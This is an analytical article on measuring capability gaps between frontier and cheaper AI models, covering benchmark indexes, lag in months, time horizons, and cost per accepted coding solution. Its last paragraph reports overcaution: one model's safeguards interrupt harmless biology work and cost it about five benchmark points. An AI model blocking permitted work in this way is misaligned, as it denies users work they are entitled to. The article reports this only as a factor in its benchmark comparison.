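Epoch AI's index rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's best mid-2026 models almost equally. In a version of the table that includes models released up to at least early August, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. The 0.8-point lead is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the May data, so revisions to the index moved its score by 2.3 points, about three times Fable 5's lead.

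The standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, 3.8 points behind Fable 5. On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Fable scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, a log-odds gap of 1.82. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a 3.8-point difference in capability would produce a log-odds gap of 0.21 × 3.8, or 0.80. Either FrontierCode is more than twice as steep as ARC-AGI, or Fable's advantage on these tasks is larger than its general advantage.

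Two models can also score close together on the index when each has a large lead on different benchmarks. The next table compares GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8. The PortBench and SWE-bench Verified results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). PortBench, which CAISI has not released, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5's lead |
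|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 158.7 | 157.7 | 0.9 |
| PortBench | 78.0% | 60.7% | 17.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67% | 59% | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.0% | 87.1% | −6.1 |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | 6.3% | 13.4% | −7.1 |

The PortBench gap is 3.6 standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Someone choosing a model to translate old programs into a new language would learn almost nothing from the one-point difference on Epoch's index.

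Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores on the general index. It publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale, so a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The software engineering index is better for comparing models on coding, but it still combines different kinds of coding.

Another solution is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which a single difficulty scale can't represent. The log-odds of success then depend on a weighted sum of the abilities, with different weights for each benchmark. Two models can therefore have the same average ability but very different expected scores on a coding test. However, more abilities take more data to estimate,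 and a new model may have only a few results.

### Rankings from wins and losses

A Bradley–Terry ranking uses only which of two models did better in each comparison. Each model has a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a task. With only two models, the best estimate of the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

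Moonshot AI's launch results for Kimi K3 provide an example. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. If the rest count as losses, K3's strength relative to each model is

- Opus 4.8: ln(30/5) = 1.79
- GPT-5.6 Sol: ln(19/16) = 0.17
- Fable 5: ln(12/23) = −0.65

Fable is therefore 1.79 + 0.65 = 2.44 stronger than Opus 4.8, so it should beat Opus on about 92% of such benchmarks. The method can rank two models this way even if nobody has compared them directly.

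Epoch's index gives a different result, with K3 at 157.3 and Opus 4.8 at 157.7. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks and ran K3 in its own harness, which may explain part of the difference. Bradley–Terry rankings also ignore the size of each win. A model that wins 30 tests by half a point and loses five by 20 points ranks high despite a lower average score.

Applying the method to individual tasks can make two close models look far apart. In the company's trial, the frontier model won 60% of the tasks that weren't ties, although it led by only four points overall.

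### Measuring the gap in months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines a model's lag as

lag = D − T

where D is the cheaper model's release date and T is the date when a frontier model first reached at least the same score. Applying this rule to Epoch's August table gives the following lags:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch index | First frontier model at that level | Lag in months |
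|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 9 | 158.9 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 9 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 155.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
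| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |

Sol and Terra have the same lag even though they are 2.2 points apart, because the frontier jumped from 158.6 to 161.7 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. A tiny difference in score can also change the lag. Luna's unrounded score is 0.01 points below GPT-5.3 Codex's. If it were 0.02 points higher, the first match would be a March model and the lag would fall from 5.1 to 4.1 months.

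Dividing the gap by the frontier's average rate of progress avoids these jumps. Epoch finds that reasoning models have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. Luna is 6.3 points behind Fable 5, or 5.4 months of progress at that rate. This method assumes that progress is steady.

### Recent estimates from Epoch AI

Most published estimates of how far models lag the frontier are for open-weight or Chinese models, which are often the cheaper options in comparisons between providers. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January.

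Epoch's calculation covers every day from January 1 to May 28. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

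This rule is generous because finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that two models are close. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, with an interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese models overlap with open-weight models, but the two groups aren't the same. For example, Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only as a service, while OpenAI, a US company, has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

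The newest estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover narrower abilities and don't measure general coding ability. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI runs the tests itself, using the same basic agent and the same token limits for every model. It downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers.

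CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a level similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly. The set included nine benchmarks, two of which were not public.

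The two software tests show why the choice of benchmarks matters:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and 16 on the private one. Contamination could explain some of the wider gap on the private test, but so could the type of work, since fixing a bug in Python requires different skills from rewriting a whole program in another language. The grading also differs, because PortBench gives partial credit.

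In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, below the 60% the older Opus 4.6 scored in CAISI's previous evaluation.

A later assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covers only cybersecurity and gives no lag in months. K3's rating has an unusually wide interval because the rating comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

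### Time horizons

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The calculation resembles item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is always shorter:

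80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386 / s)

A comment on *How far behind are open models* gives METR's time horizons for Kimi K2 as 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These figures imply that s is about 0.71 and that K2 would complete a four-hour task about 19% of the time.

The gap between two models can depend on the success threshold. Suppose a frontier model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a cheaper one has a 50% horizon of two hours. Suppose also that the cheaper model is less consistent on shorter tasks, so its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

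| Model | s | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1.0 | 240 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Cheaper model | 0.6 | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |

The frontier model's horizon is twice as long as the cheaper model's at 50% but 3.8 times as long at 80%. If frontier horizons double every five months at both thresholds, the cheaper model is five months behind at 50% and nearly ten at 80%. If both models had the same s, the ratio and the lag would be the same at both thresholds. For unattended work, the lag at 80% is more relevant.

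Time horizons also depend on how many tokens a model may use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon on security tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a limit of 10 million tokens. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the reported doubling time of 5.7 months. By comparison, the paper reports that the open-weight GLM-5 is only 5.7 months behind the frontier. Part of the increase in Codex's horizon may come from the second try rather than the larger limit.

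When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of a model's METR time horizon. If that still holds, the eight-point gap between open-weight and frontier models means that frontier models have a time horizon about three times as long.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates for GLM-5.2 range from about three months to seven:

| Basis of the estimate | Matching frontier model | Lag in months |
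|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index, using the D − T rule | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

One reason is the mix of public and private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, so its own figure may be too low.

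A model's lag in coding can also differ from its lag in other abilities. Using Artificial Analysis' data, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* found that open models' lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while their average lag over 18 measures stayed just under five months. This suggests that open models have nearly caught up in coding, but CAISI's PortBench results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 suggest that they haven't.

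The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. The D − T rule measures it on the day a model comes out. Epoch's daily average also counts the time before a better open model replaces that model, which makes the estimate longer, but Epoch's generous rule for catching up makes it shorter. Every estimate depends on which frontier models are counted. Companies don't always release their strongest models, and the lag would be longer if unreleased models were included.

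A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring the lag on its own tasks. It would run the cheaper model and several older frontier models in the same harness, with enough tasks to tell them apart. If the cheaper model clearly beats a frontier model released nine months before it and clearly loses to one released five months before it, its lag on that work is between five and nine months.

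## Cost per task at equal quality

A model several months behind the frontier can still be the better choice if it does the same work for much less money. The price per token is a poor guide to this. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for its two highest tiers on FrontierCode 2.0, and the tier with the cheaper tokens didn't always have the cheaper tasks:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
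|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | Nearly the same as Opus 5.5 at max | $6.72 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 |

Opus tokens cost half as much as Fable tokens, yet Opus at max effort cost nearly twice as much per task as Fable at high. Raising Fable from xhigh to max tripled its cost and lowered its score by 3.4 points. The costs come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by Franzen and by Aleinikov (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these costs and the scores for Opus and for Fable at xhigh.

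### Why token prices mislead

An agent's bill grows faster than the number of steps it takes, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. Caching makes this affordable because the provider charges a higher rate to store text the first time, but a much lower rate each time the model rereads it. Storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens on Fable and $5 on Opus, while rereading it costs $0.20 on both.

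Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. On each turn, the model rereads the full history, writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens of results. It reads 3.45 million tokens in total over 50 turns and 11.9 million over 100.

| Model and turns | Rereading cached text | Storing new text | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, 50 turns | $0.67 | $0.59 | $1.00 | $2.26 |
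| Fable 5.2, 50 turns | $0.67 | $1.18 | $2.00 | $3.85 |
| Opus 5.5, 100 turns | $2.34 | $1.09 | $2.00 | $5.43 |

For the same 50 turns, Fable costs 1.7 times as much as Opus, because cached text costs the same for both. If Opus needs twice as many turns, it costs 41% more than Fable. Without caching, Fable's 50 turns would cost $29.60.

Real agents also read far more tokens than they write. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens on the firm's general Intelligence Index, a ratio of about 103 to one. The input would have cost about $226,000 at full price, or less than $6,000 if every input token had been a cached reread, compared with $11,000 for the output.

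On FrontierCode, Opus at max must therefore have used many more tokens than Fable at high. Assuming both had the same mix of token types, Opus used between 1.9 times as many (if nearly all were cached rereads) and 3.8 times as many (if none were).

Cost per task can also fall by more than token prices between model versions. When Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, it cut the main token prices by 20% but said that typical workloads would cost about 40% less (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The new model would have had to use about 25% fewer tokens to reach that saving if every price had fallen by 20%, but a smaller reduction may have been enough because the price of rereading cached text fell by 60%.

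GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol on the general index ($0.72 against $1.05), according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The two models had the same input and output prices, and GPT-6.1 Sol generated 10% to 30% more output tokens, so the saving must have come from the input. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input, and the model may also have used fewer input tokens.

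A much higher token price can also raise the cost per task only slightly. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra cost $7.09 per coding task, about 15% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its tokens cost 2.5 times as much. At that price, using a third as many tokens should have made Astra about 17% cheaper than Sol, but most of the tokens it saved were probably cheap cached ones.

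These costs all use list prices. Artificial Analysis points out that many programmers pay for a subscription instead. For them, using a model that needs more tokens may mean reaching a usage limit sooner without changing the monthly bill.

### Comparing whole curves

Anthropic's figures show that Fable at high effort is a better buy than Opus at max on FrontierCode, but not that it is a better buy than Opus at medium, the default setting and the one Osmani recommends starting with. Costs often rise fastest at max. Fable cost 6.7 times as much per task at max as at high.

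A fair comparison needs a curve for each model, with cost on one axis, score on the other and a point for every effort level. This invented example has four levels:

| Effort | Frontier model | Cheaper model | Gap at the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% for $2.00 | 40% for $0.40 | 10 |
| Medium | 58% for $4.00 | 50% for $1.00 | 8 |
| High | 64% for $8.00 | 56% for $3.00 | 8 |
| Max | 65% for $20.00 | 60% for $9.00 | 5 |

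A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting is better on score or cost without being worse on the other. Six of these eight settings are on it. The frontier model at low effort is not, because the cheaper model at medium gets the same score for half the price. The cheaper model at max is not either, because the frontier model at high scores four points more for a dollar less. A buyer who cares only about score and cost can ignore these two settings.

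The curves also show the gap at equal cost. At $2.00 a task, the frontier model scores 50% at low effort. The cheaper model scores 53% for the same average cost if half the tasks run at medium effort and half at high, so it leads by three points. The frontier model leads by 1.3 points at $4.00 a task and by 4.7 points at $8.00.

The same curves can be used to compare cost at equal scores. To reach 50%, the cheaper model costs half as much as the frontier model. To reach 58%, it has to run half the tasks at max, which raises its average cost to $6.00 per task, 50% more than the frontier model. It can't reach 64% at any cost. The claim that it offers "half the cost for the same quality" is therefore true at 50% but not at the two higher scores.

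Sometimes one model scores higher than another at every cost tested, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the budget, at least within that range. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Mythos 5 did better than the other models charted at every price, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In Artificial Analysis' coding results from September 2026, a new model, GPT-6 Astra, displaced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from the cost-quality frontier. Astra scored 62 at $7.09 a task, while Fable 5.1 scored 62 at about $12 and Opus 5 scored 60 at about $10. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 55 but stayed on the frontier because it cost less than Astra, at about $6.20.

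Random variation affects these charts too. A one-point lead can put a model on the frontier, even though a lead that small is well within chance on tests of this size. A large difference in cost is more reliable than a small difference in score, although a few very long attempts can raise an average cost considerably.

### Near-equal scores at a fraction of the cost

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the general index at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had been released less than eleven weeks earlier.

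This result was for overall ability. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.2 Sol at max effort scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, the model it replaced. The main cause was a 14-point drop on the questions about code, where it more often left out key facts. That drop alone would have lowered the index by 4.7 points, so the model must have gained about five points in total on the other two tests, in which agents change code and use the command line. GPT-6.2 Sol may well be better than GPT-6.1 Sol for writing patches, despite its lower coding score.

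In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort scored one point above GPT-6 Astra on its coding index, for less than 15% of the cost per task. At max effort, Sol scored two points below Astra. The one-point lead means little, because picking the best of several effort levels after seeing the results favors one that scored well by luck. The sevenfold difference in cost is far too large to be explained by luck.

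Costs have also been falling quickly over longer periods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the token price for a given level of benchmark performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. After eleven weeks, those rates would leave the price at about 61% and 23% of its starting value, respectively. Sol's drop to 15% was therefore unusually fast, although it is measured in cost per task rather than token price.

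The rate at which costs fall also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the expected cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024 competition. Neither test measures coding, so these rates can't show exactly how fast the cost of a merged patch is falling.

### Cost per accepted solution

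A cost per task includes the failed attempts, but a company wants working solutions. It also has to pay someone to find out which attempts worked. Let c be the cost of an attempt, r the cost of reviewing it and p the chance that it succeeds. If each retry has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before, the average number of attempts until one succeeds is 1/p. So

cost per accepted solution = (c + r) / p

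Suppose the cheaper model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while the frontier model costs $6 and succeeds 75% of the time.

| Cost of reviewing one attempt | Cheaper model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.67 | $8.00 |
| $5 | $10.00 | $14.67 |
| $19 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| $50 | $85.00 | $74.67 |

With free review, the cheaper model costs about a fifth as much per solution. Once a review costs more than $19, the frontier model becomes the cheaper choice because it needs fewer of them. For an engineer whose time costs $60 an hour, that is 19 minutes of review. The general formula for the break-even point, with the subscripts F for the frontier model and C for the cheaper one, is

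r = (p_C × c_F − p_F × c_C) / (p_F − p_C)

The break-even review cost is calculated by dividing by the gap in success rates, so a small error in measuring the gap can change the result a lot. If the cheaper model's true success rate were 65%, the break-even point would be $31.50, and at 55% it would be $12.75. If a trial shows only that the gap is between 10 and 20 points, the company can't tell which model is cheaper for review costs between $12.75 and $31.50.

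The same formula can show whether more effort saves money. If Fable at high scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, moving to xhigh would raise the cost from $6.72 to $14.19 and the score by 3.6 points. That would save money only if reviewing an attempt cost more than about $88. FrontierCode scores include partial credit for quality, so they aren't success rates, but this doesn't change the result if successful attempts earn the same average credit at both settings. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, Fable scored 49% at both settings, and with those scores the extra effort would never save money.

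Some testers now report the cost per correct answer. Shrout (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*, reports that the model cost $2.46 per correct task on a test of business work, the highest of any model above the test's baseline. Because Fable also made 42% fewer weighted errors than Opus 5, a company that checks every answer could still spend less overall with Fable if the $2.46 covers only the model's bill.

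Automated tests can replace much of the human review, but they let some faulty patches through. Suppose the tests cost nothing and pass all correct patches and 20% of faulty ones. Then 11.8% of the patches accepted from the cheaper model are faulty, compared with 6.3% of those from the frontier model. Counting only the models' bills, an accepted patch costs $1.47 from the cheaper model and $7.50 from the frontier model. The frontier model is the better choice when repairing the damage from a faulty patch costs more than about $109 on average. A bug in an internal report might cost less than that, but one in a payment system could cost far more.

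### When to stop retrying

Retries help less than the formula predicts because a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, as DeepSWE-Preview's repeated runs showed.

Suppose 20% of a company's tasks are impossible for the cheaper model, and it has a 75% chance of solving any other task on each attempt. Its average success rate is still 60%, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. The last column assumes that an attempt costs $1 and a review costs $10.

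| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier ones failed | Cost per additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $18 |
| Second | 37.5% | $29 |
| Third | 15% | $73 |
| Fourth | 4.4% | $249 |

The company should stop retrying when another method would solve the task for less. If an engineer can do it by hand for $60, one retry is worthwhile, but no more. Without a limit on retries, an agent would never finish the impossible tasks, so its cost per solution would be infinite.

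### Escalating to a stronger model

Another option after a failure is escalation, or passing the task to a stronger model. How well this works depends on the stronger model's success rate on the tasks the cheaper one failed, which is usually well below its average. In the company's trial described earlier, the frontier model solved 64% of all tasks on its first attempt (96 of 150), but only 30% of the tasks that the cheaper model failed (18 of 60).

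The next table applies the same costs to those first attempts: $1 per attempt for the cheaper model, $6 per attempt for the frontier model, and $10 per review. It also includes an assumed $100 for an engineer to finish each unsolved task.

| Plan | Tasks solved | Models | Review | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model only | 90 | $150 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,650 |
| Frontier model only | 96 | $900 | $1,500 | $5,400 | $7,800 |
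| Frontier model, then cheaper model | 108 | $954 | $2,040 | $4,200 | $7,194 |
| Cheaper model, then frontier model | 108 | $510 | $2,100 | $4,200 | $6,810 |

Running the cheaper model first and sending the tasks it fails to the frontier model costs the least. It also solves 12 more tasks than the frontier model alone, because the cheaper model solves some tasks that the frontier model fails. Discordance therefore makes the cheaper model more useful in combination with the frontier model, even though it makes it a worse replacement. Token costs are a small part of the total in every plan, so solving a few more tasks is worth more than halving the price of tokens.

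These figures assume that the review catches every failure. If it catches a share d of the cheaper model's failures, and the frontier model solves 30% of those, the plan solves 90 + 18d tasks. If d is below one-third, the plan solves fewer tasks than the frontier model alone. If d is one-half, it solves 99, but about 40 faulty patches pass the review, compared with 27 if the company used only the frontier model with the same review.

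Wrongly rejecting correct patches also costs money. If the review rejects 10% of the cheaper model's correct patches, the company pays for nine unnecessary attempts by the frontier model, and about one of those would fail. Passing the tests doesn't reliably indicate success either, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed.

Osmani suggests raising the effort level as far as high before trying a bigger model. Beyond high, one more level can cost as much as moving to the next model up, so he advises testing that model at a lower effort. He recommends moving from Opus to Fable when Opus at high effort still falls short.

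Handing over a half-finished task adds a cost because the new model can't reuse text cached for the old one. Storing 200,000 tokens of history in Fable's cache costs $2.00, while rereading them with a model that had already cached them would cost $0.04. Starting again from the original request avoids this cost and keeps the stronger model from continuing a mistaken approach.

Franzen notes that a cheaper model can also consult Fable as an advisor when it gets stuck. This uses less of Fable's time than handing over the task. But the cheaper model has to detect that it is stuck, so Fable won't catch mistakes that the cheaper model misses.

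### Time per task

Waiting for a slow attempt can cost more than its tokens. On its general index, Artificial Analysis measured an average of 44.1 minutes per task for Fable 5.2 at max effort, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. The firm's coding tests count both the time the model spends generating tokens and the time the agent spends running commands. On those tests, Fable 5.2 at high effort took 31 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 at max effort, which had cheaper tokens, took 1.1 hours.

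If someone has to wait for the result, the cost of their time belongs in the formula:

cost per accepted solution = (c + r + w × t) / p

Here, t is the time per attempt in hours and w is the cost of an hour's delay. For an engineer who does nothing else while waiting, w could be $60, and the 35-minute difference between Fable and Opus would be worth $35 per attempt. For a job that runs overnight, w is close to zero. Most work falls in between, since engineers can usually switch to another task but lose some time doing so.

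Retries add delay when they run one after another. An agent that takes 1.4 hours per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time needs an average of 2.3 hours to produce a working patch, not counting review, while one that takes 31 minutes and succeeds 75% of the time needs an average of 41 minutes. Running several attempts at once avoids this delay, but the company then pays for all of them, even if the first would have been enough.

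Buyers can also pay for speed directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Tests and other commands still take just as long. Suppose a task costs $7 and takes 30 minutes, half of it spent generating tokens. Fast mode would save at most nine minutes and add about $7, so it is worth buying only if an hour of delay costs the buyer more than about $47.

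## What near-parity in coding shows about overall capability

A company that finds a cheap model as good as a frontier model on its coding tasks may start using it for contracts, research and customer questions too. A regulator may assume that the two models are equally dangerous. Both infer equal coding ability from equal scores on a coding test, and then equal general ability from equal coding ability. In results from 2026, each inference held in some cases and failed in others.

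### Equal on one coding test

In Artificial Analysis' tests at max effort, Sonnet 5.5 scored one point higher than Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and five points lower on FrontierCode 2.0. Sonnet might therefore be as good as Opus at command-line jobs with explicit goals, but worse at writing code that a maintainer would merge.

The evidence for this is weak. Sonnet's one-point lead on Terminal-Bench amounts to less than one of the benchmark's 66 tasks. If Sonnet and Opus disagree as often as the two models in the company's trial did, then with three attempts per task, the gap has a standard error of about 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.9 on FrontierCode. Sonnet's lead could easily be luck. Opus's lead on FrontierCode is 1.7 standard errors, so it is probably real.

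On the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus scores 64.8% (±3.1) and Sonnet 61.8% (±2.9). The three-point gap is smaller than the combined margin of √(3.1² + 2.9²), or 4.2 points, and that margin covers only variation between runs, not the choice of tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives Sonnet 70.6% on the same benchmark. That is 8.8 points above the leaderboard figure, a larger difference than the one between Sonnet and Opus in either set of results.

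Another pair of Anthropic models looked just as close until they were compared on a harder test. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it said the model performed close to Opus 4.8, and the scores it published largely supported this. The Decoder lists 80.4% for Sonnet and 82.7% for Opus on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 57.4% and 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Sonnet was three rating points ahead on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the harder test, Sonnet 5 solved 12.4% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 23.6%.

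The next table compares five pairs of models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the newer version 4.0. The 2.1 scores for the first pair come from Anthropic. The other 2.1 scores come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which ran every model in the Terminus-2 harness. The 4.0 scores come from the official leaderboard, where these models ran in their providers' own harnesses.

| Models compared | Gap on version 2.1 | Gap on version 4.0 |
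|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.1 | 16.6 |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

All five pairs were within five points on version 2.1, but only two were that close on version 4.0. The change of harness may explain some of this, but probably not a shift of 17 points. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also tied at 67 on a coding agent index, and that Opus 5 had its widest margin in learning unfamiliar environments. Tying on an average of several coding tests did not guarantee that two models would tie on another.

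Sonnet 5.5 is the exception. It stayed close to Opus 5.5 on the harder version, so its near-parity in command-line work is much more credible than Sonnet 5's was.

### Equal at coding, unequal elsewhere

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are 3.6 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0. Elsewhere in the results that Anthropic published in November 2026, the difference between them ranges from a large lead for Fable to a small one for Opus:

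| Test | What it measures | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that a project would accept | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 41.3% | about 21% |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head | Knowledge work, ranked by comparing results | 1,785 | 1,800 |

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%.

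Fable completes about twice as many of these projects as Opus. Its lead in log-odds is about 0.97, compared with 0.14 on FrontierCode. With 240 projects in the index, a 20-point gap is about five standard errors, even without pairing the results. GPT-6 Astra also scored about 21%, although it was within seven points of Fable on FrontierCode.

On AA-Briefcase, Opus leads Fable by 15 rating points, which means it would win only about 52% of direct comparisons if the ratings work like chess ratings. Franzen notes that Fable meets the test's written requirements more often, so the two ways of scoring the same work rank the models differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, sees a pattern, because Opus also leads slightly on GDPval-AA, and on both benchmarks a judge evaluates the finished work instead of applying a fully objective test. Opus may produce documents that judges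 prefer to read.

The cheaper model can also be the one with the hidden advantage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1, then the more expensive tier, on most work. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports Terminal-Bench, lists both models among the leaders on several tests:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
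| LibraryDesignBench (designing code libraries) | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench CLI (changes across several files) | 16.6% | 14.5% | 2.1 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 39.3% | 34.7% | 4.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% | 57.9% | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (researchers' own workflows) | 63.3% | 40.0% | 23.3 |

The models are between one and seven points apart on the four software tests, but 23 points apart on scientific work. A laboratory choosing between them from their coding scores would not have expected the larger gap.

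Fable's safeguards could explain part of that difference, since they can interrupt harmless work in biology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although the two have the same weights. If the loss was as large on the official version 4.0 run, Opus led the underlying model by only about two points.

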